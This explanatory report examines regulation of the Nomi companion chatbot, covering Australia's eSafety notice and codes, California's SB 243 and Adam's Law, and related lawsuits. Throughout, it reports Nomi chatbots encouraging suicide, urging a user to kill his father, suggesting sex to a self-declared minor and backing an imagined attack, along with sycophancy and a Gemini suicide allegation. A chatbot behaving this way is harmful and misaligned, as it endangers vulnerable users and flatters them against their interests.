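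After the reporting period, Glimpse AI gave every Nomi what it called "a hidden, always present, and expanded system instruction" to reject child abuse and encouragement of self-harm. The company placed it in the "Boundaries" section of the description that shapes each Nomi's character. Because the instruction is a company-imposed limit on what a Nomi may write, it is hard to distinguish from what the support specialist had called censorship.

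The company could have made this change when Nowatzki first complained. Nobody has published a test of whether it works.

Glimpse AI did defend one omission, its lack of sentiment analysis, on technical grounds. This software judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral and can warn when a conversation is going badly. eSafety had asked about it, and none of the four companies used it. Glimpse AI argued that a language model learns to detect a user's feelings during training, and that well-trained models are "more capable of detecting and responding intuitively and empathetically" when someone is distressed. Chai argued instead that sentiment analysis is the wrong tool for fiction, and said that it used a classifier to identify what the user was trying to do.

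Glimpse AI is probably right that a good language model detects distress better than a simple sentiment score. Someone who has calmly decided to die may sound content, and Nowatzki's wish to join Erin might have scored as romantic. eSafety itself recommends fine-tuned language models for this work because they can interpret context and coded language.

But this argument is about which kind of software interprets conversations best, and it does not justify relying only on the model that writes the replies. If that model misinterprets a user's message, or interprets the message correctly but still generates a reply that agrees, as Crystal seems to have done, nothing else can catch the mistake. A second language model could interpret the same conversation with the subtlety Glimpse AI wants, then trigger a referral or block the reply.

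### How many children use Nomi

eSafety calls the four services among the most popular AI companions for children in Australia, which is true but makes Nomi sound bigger than it is. In its 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used some kind of AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Character.AI accounted for 5%, Chai for 1%, Chub AI for 0.4% and Nomi for 0.3%.

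That 0.3% is about six respondents. If the same share held across Australia's roughly 2.5 million children in this age group, about 7,500 would have tried Nomi at some point. With so few respondents, random error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 17,000, and some of these children may have opened the app only once. The often quoted estimate of 200,000 children covers all AI companions.

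A few thousand children are still worth protecting from an app that allows sexual and violent conversations. But most of Nomi's users are presumably adults, as the company intends, and a notice about child safety is only indirect evidence of how well the app protects those adults.

### The codes and what has followed

Since March 9, 2026, Glimpse AI has also been subject to the Age-Restricted Material Codes, which eSafety can enforce. The codes aim to keep under-18s away from pornography, extreme violence and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The technology industry drafted them, and eSafety finished registering them in September 2025. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots* describes them as what the industry itself considers "proportionate and feasible". A company that breaches a direction to comply could face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

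Under the codes, companion apps must either stop generating restricted material or use age assurance, meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age, to keep children away from it. An app for adults can therefore comply without changing much of what it writes to them. According to eSafety, companion chatbots must also provide appropriate crisis and mental health information, which Nomi had failed to do when it detected self-harm.

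Cardinell had told Duffy that he supported stronger age checks if users could remain anonymous. The codes partly allow for this. According to eSafety's briefs, government ID cannot be the only way for users to prove their age, and the regulator does not expect companies to keep personal information.

Glimpse AI promised eSafety that it would add "further age assurance functionality" and said that it had improved, or intended to improve, its detection of child abuse and self-harm material. A week before the deadline, it told Reuters that it planned to comply with the codes but did not explain how. Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) describes a review of the 50 most popular text-based AI products, which found that 30 had taken no apparent steps to comply.

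The other three recipients of the notice made more concrete changes. Character.AI introduced age assurance in Australia and removed chat for under-18s, and Chai stopped offering free access there. Chub AI had already withdrawn from the country on October 1, 2025, while eSafety was discussing the Expectations with it. It is unclear whether Glimpse AI has introduced the checks it promised.

By early December 2026, eSafety had announced no enforcement action against Glimpse AI, and there was no public sign that Nomi had left Australia. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, labels the case "under investigation" but lists only the October notice and the March findings. eSafety's briefs from the spring of 2026 name companion chatbots as an enforcement priority. They record meetings between January and April with Chai and Character.AI about the notices, but none with Glimpse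 AI. The regulator may have contacted the company in other ways, since it was also asking the most used companion services to assess their own risks.

eSafety (2026) first enforced the codes two months after they took effect, giving an unnamed "nudify" service 14 days to keep children out. Such services turn photographs of real people into fake sexual images. This one had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, and its provider had ignored the regulator's attempts to contact it. In *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, eSafety promises action against "systemic non-compliance", so a small app whose maker responds to the regulator may not be an early priority.

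App stores may restrict children's access to Nomi before eSafety does. Apple announced in February 2026 that it would tighten age checks for adult apps in Australia, and the age assurance rules for app stores took effect on September 9. Nomi is rated 18+ on the App Store, so those checks should apply to it. However, they would not stop a child from using Nomi in a web browser, which is how Ciriello reached it.

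Parliament went further on November 25, 2026, when it passed a law creating a "digital duty of care", a general obligation on technology companies to prevent online harm, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The lower house had amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of people. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the amendment does not prohibit children from using AI chatbots. The first powers, which take effect in December, cover nudify services and penalties for ignoring removal notices, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

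## Nomi in the arguments for regulating companion chatbots

Critics have also cited recorded conversations with Nomi to argue for new laws outside Australia, mainly in the United States, where Glimpse AI is based, though they have asked for quite different things. New York and California have since passed rules for companion chatbots that would have covered some of those conversations, but not the most violent ones.

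### What the critics asked for

In The Conversation, Ciriello made the most drastic proposal, urging lawmakers to consider banning AI companions that foster emotional connections without "essential safeguards", such as detecting mental health crises and directing users to professional help. He also wanted online regulators to heavily fine companies whose chatbots incite crimes, and to shut down repeat offenders.

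The ban is less strict than it sounds, because a company could avoid it with a classifier and a crisis referral, roughly what Nowatzki had requested. Those safeguards might have interrupted Ciriello's session when he mentioned suicide, but not during the earlier child abuse scenarios, which only the fines would address.

Common Sense Media called for a ban on companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and for age checks that do not rely on the user's word. Steyer used Nomi and Character.AI as examples but stressed that the problem extended beyond them, and he supported bills in California and New York. This argument depends very little on Nomi, because the group would want to keep children away from even a safer version of it.

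Henry Fraser, the Queensland law lecturer, thought that controlling a chatbot's words would leave "gaps". He told ABC that the risk also "comes from what it feels like to talk to a chatbot", which is like talking to a person. He said the tech world had known this since the 1960s, presumably referring to ELIZA, a simple therapist program that people confided in. Fraser wanted reminders that the bot is not human and measures against addiction. He was especially worried that Glimpse AI advertises a companion "with a soul", since a user may take a friend's advice more seriously than a search result. If he is right, a harmful reply that gets past a filter is more dangerous in a companion app than elsewhere.

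Fraser did not want to abolish companion chatbots. He said they could be far better than loneliness, and that patients might one day use them as part of a treatment that professionals monitor. McCarthy also opposes an outright ban, although his own Nomi had urged him to commit murder. He would like protections for young people.

### Two letters from state attorneys general

American state attorneys general have twice sent letters addressed to 13 AI companies and products, including "Nomi AI". The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the first letter on August 25, 2025, on behalf of 44 of them. They were reacting to internal Meta documents that allowed chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", and also mentioned lawsuits over chatbots from Google and Character.AI. They warned the companies that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it",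 but proposed no specific enforcement and did not ask for a reply.

In the second letter, dated December 9, 42 attorneys general objected to "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). They used "delusional" for false or misleading replies, including those in which a chatbot poses as human. They listed six deaths and asked each company to commit by January 16, 2026 to 16 safeguards, including safety tests before release, permanent on-screen warnings, recall procedures and independent audits. It is unclear whether Glimpse AI answered.

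Neither letter describes anything a Nomi did. Glimpse AI appears only as an addressee, so the letters are not evidence of misconduct by the company. The attorneys general may simply have compiled a list of well-known chatbots. They listed Replika and its maker, Luka, as separate recipients.

The December letter still fits Nomi better than the August one. Cardinell calls sycophancy the hardest problem in companion AI. The attorneys general partly blamed sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method Glimpse AI told eSafety it uses. Maryland's attorney general, whose state is home to the company's office, did not sign in August but signed in December, according to the list in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The December letter also cites a Maryland law that prohibits companies from encouraging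 children to act against their own best interests.

### What became law

New York acted first, and since November 5, 2025, companies that offer AI companions there have had to disclose that the companion is an AI, detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (Mitrani). WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul sent AI companies an open letter reminding them of the law.

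California's legislature passed two bills in 2025. SB 243 set basic duties for companion chatbots. AB 1064 would have gone much further by prohibiting companies from offering minors a companion that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, Newsday reported.

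Common Sense Media had backed both bills, but it withdrew its support for SB 243 after amendments that child safety advocates considered too generous to the industry. Over the same period, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, went from opposing SB 243 to supporting it, according to CalMatters (2025). On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign."

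The Nomi recordings would have mattered most under AB 1064. A single conversation like McCarthy's can show that a chatbot is capable of encouraging violence, though not how often it does so. After several published cases, Glimpse AI could hardly have argued that another was unforeseeable.

Newsom had promised a new bill for 2026. Common Sense Media and OpenAI first jointly proposed a ballot measure, then halted it in favor of ordinary legislation. The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

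Members of Congress also made chatbot proposals in 2025. Most of that year's state and federal proposals focused on transparency, safety protocols and young users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). The federal proposals had not filled the gap in federal regulation by December, when Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, was still calling it an "inexcusable federal vacuum."

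### California's SB 243, duty by duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, a description that fits Nomi well.

The duty most relevant to Nomi is the crisis protocol, because it protects adults as well as children. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Nowatzki told both Erin and Crystal that he was suicidal, so under this duty he would have received the helpline message he later requested. The duty should also apply to Crystal's two proactive messages, since the law covers content "to the user" even when the user hasn't just typed something.

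Nomi made no such referrals in the quarter that eSafety asked about. If it still made none in January 2026, Glimpse AI was violating SB 243. But the law requires a protocol rather than a result, so a company with a reasonable filter that missed one of Crystal's messages might not have broken it.

Cardinell also has a legitimate complaint about the wording. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". A cautious company could take this to mean that its chatbot should stop talking as soon as a user mentions suicide, which is the rejection Cardinell fears. Adam's Law has better wording, which targets statements that *promote* suicide or self-harm, but it uses that wording only for children.

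Reminders that the chatbot is artificial would have made little difference in these tests. For adults, SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and Nowatzki clearly was not. Minors must get a reminder and a suggestion to take a break at least every three hours, but Ciriello's whole session lasted less than 90 minutes, and Crystal needed only six prompts. New York requires regular reminders for adults too, but they would come just as late. Reminders are better suited to Fraser's concern that attachment grows slowly, which none of these short tests could measure.

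SB 243's protections for minors apply only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor. McCarthy told his Nomi that he was 15, and it suggested a sexual act to him. The law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct, so it would probably cover this reply if Glimpse AI knew his age. But Nomi's age check has every user confirm that they are an adult, and a court might have to decide whether a company knows what a user has told only its chatbot. Until a court decides that, companies have a reason not to find out which of their users are children.

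SB 243 imposes no duty concerning violence against other people, so it does not cover the instructions to kill McCarthy's father or the support for Ciriello's imaginary terrorist attack, which are probably the most quoted replies that any Nomi has written.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. By comparison, Nomi's terms of service limited the company's liability for AI-related harm to $100, according to The Conversation. The annual reports could also help researchers, because they must include the number of crisis referrals, and the state will publish the data. For Nomi, that would be the first public figure on how often users bring up suicide.

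### What Adam's Law changes for an adults-only app

Adam's Law fills the gap on violence, but only for children. It requires apps that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging a child to hurt others, expressing romantic interest in the child or claiming to be conscious (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). These apps must also turn off push notifications and, in most cases, long-term memory by default.

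An app that excludes children avoids these duties, but it must determine its users' ages and publish a description of its method. Normally, the phone's operating system or app store sends the app the user's age bracket. A company that prefers not to check ages must treat all its users as children. Glimpse AI could hardly do that, because romance, memory and unprompted messages are much of what it sells, so in practice it will have to replace its honor system.

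The law does not delay the age requirement, so it seems to apply from January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws signed in 2026. Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's duties toward known minors, apparently on the same day, but most of the replacements begin on July 1. For those six months, California may have fewer specific protections for children who use companion chatbots than it has now.

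A working age check would have stopped McCarthy's fictional 15-year-old before the conversation began. It would have done nothing for an adult like Nowatzki.

### Objections to the new rules

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed an early version of SB 243. According to The Markup, it argued in a letter to a legislator that the bill "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny" and that age verification "threatens the free speech and privacy of all users". The privacy argument is strong for an app like Nomi, because a company has to check adults as well to identify the children, and many adults tell a Nomi things they would not want connected with their names.

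The age bracket in Adam's Law comes close to the anonymous check that Cardinell favors, since the app receives a user's approximate age without needing a name or an ID. Some of the privacy problem remains, because the phone's operating system or the app store has to hold the information instead, and users who reach Nomi through a browser may need a different check.

The free speech argument is stronger against rules about what a chatbot may write to an adult than against a crisis referral, which does not restrict the rest of the conversation. Ciriello anticipated this argument and replied that the First Amendment has exceptions, such as incitement to violence. But American courts define incitement narrowly, and a private role-play will not always qualify.

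The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted SB 243 to define companion chatbots more clearly and opposed letting private individuals sue, but the right to sue stayed in the bill. TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, later thanked Newsom for vetoing AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

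Rules written with larger companies in mind could be hardest on Glimpse AI, which has seven employees. OpenAI can support Adam's Law because it has the money to hire people to comply with it. Some safeguards in the attorneys general's December letter, such as separating decisions about revenue from decisions about safety, make little sense for a company as small as Glimpse AI, where one founder presumably makes both. Independent audits would also cost a small company a far larger share of its income than they would a large one.

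California has partly accepted this argument. Adam's Law does not require audits of companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032, and it never requires them for apps that exclude children. The threshold is very generous, and it depends on a company's revenue instead of the number of children who use its product or the harm it could do them. Crisis referrals differ from audits because they cost little, and a suicidal user needs the helpline number just as much when the company is small.

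### Deaths, lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Campaigners have drawn some of their most shocking transcripts from Nomi, but deaths linked to other chatbots have influenced lawmakers more. Megan Garcia testified for SB 243 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following an intimate relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Even Ciriello's article about Nomi used Character.AI and Replika for its examples of real-world harm.

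The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes Garcia's suit against Character.AI and a California couple's against OpenAI. Families filed three more complaints against Character.AI and Google within two days in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). No lawsuit over a death or injury appears to name Glimpse AI, and nobody has publicly tied a death to a Nomi.

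The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also left the company out when it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that month. SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) reports that the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character Technologies, Snap, X.AI and Instagram. The FTC wanted to know how they evaluated the safety of their chatbots, limited use by children and informed parents of the risks. eSafety put similar questions to Glimpse AI a month later.

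The lack of a known death is weak evidence that Nomi is safe, because Nomi is so small. Even if Nomi were ten times as dangerous per download, Character.AI would have more than 40 deaths for every one at Nomi because it has so many more downloads. Families also have to find the conversations before they can sue over them.

A lawsuit against Google makes Nowatzki's experiment harder to dismiss as a stunt. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. According to CBS News, his family's complaint alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot convinced him that dying would unite him with his sentient "AI wife" in the metaverse. Google can contest these allegations in court, and they concern a different model from Nomi's. But they closely resemble the scenario Nowatzki had played out with Erin less than a year earlier.
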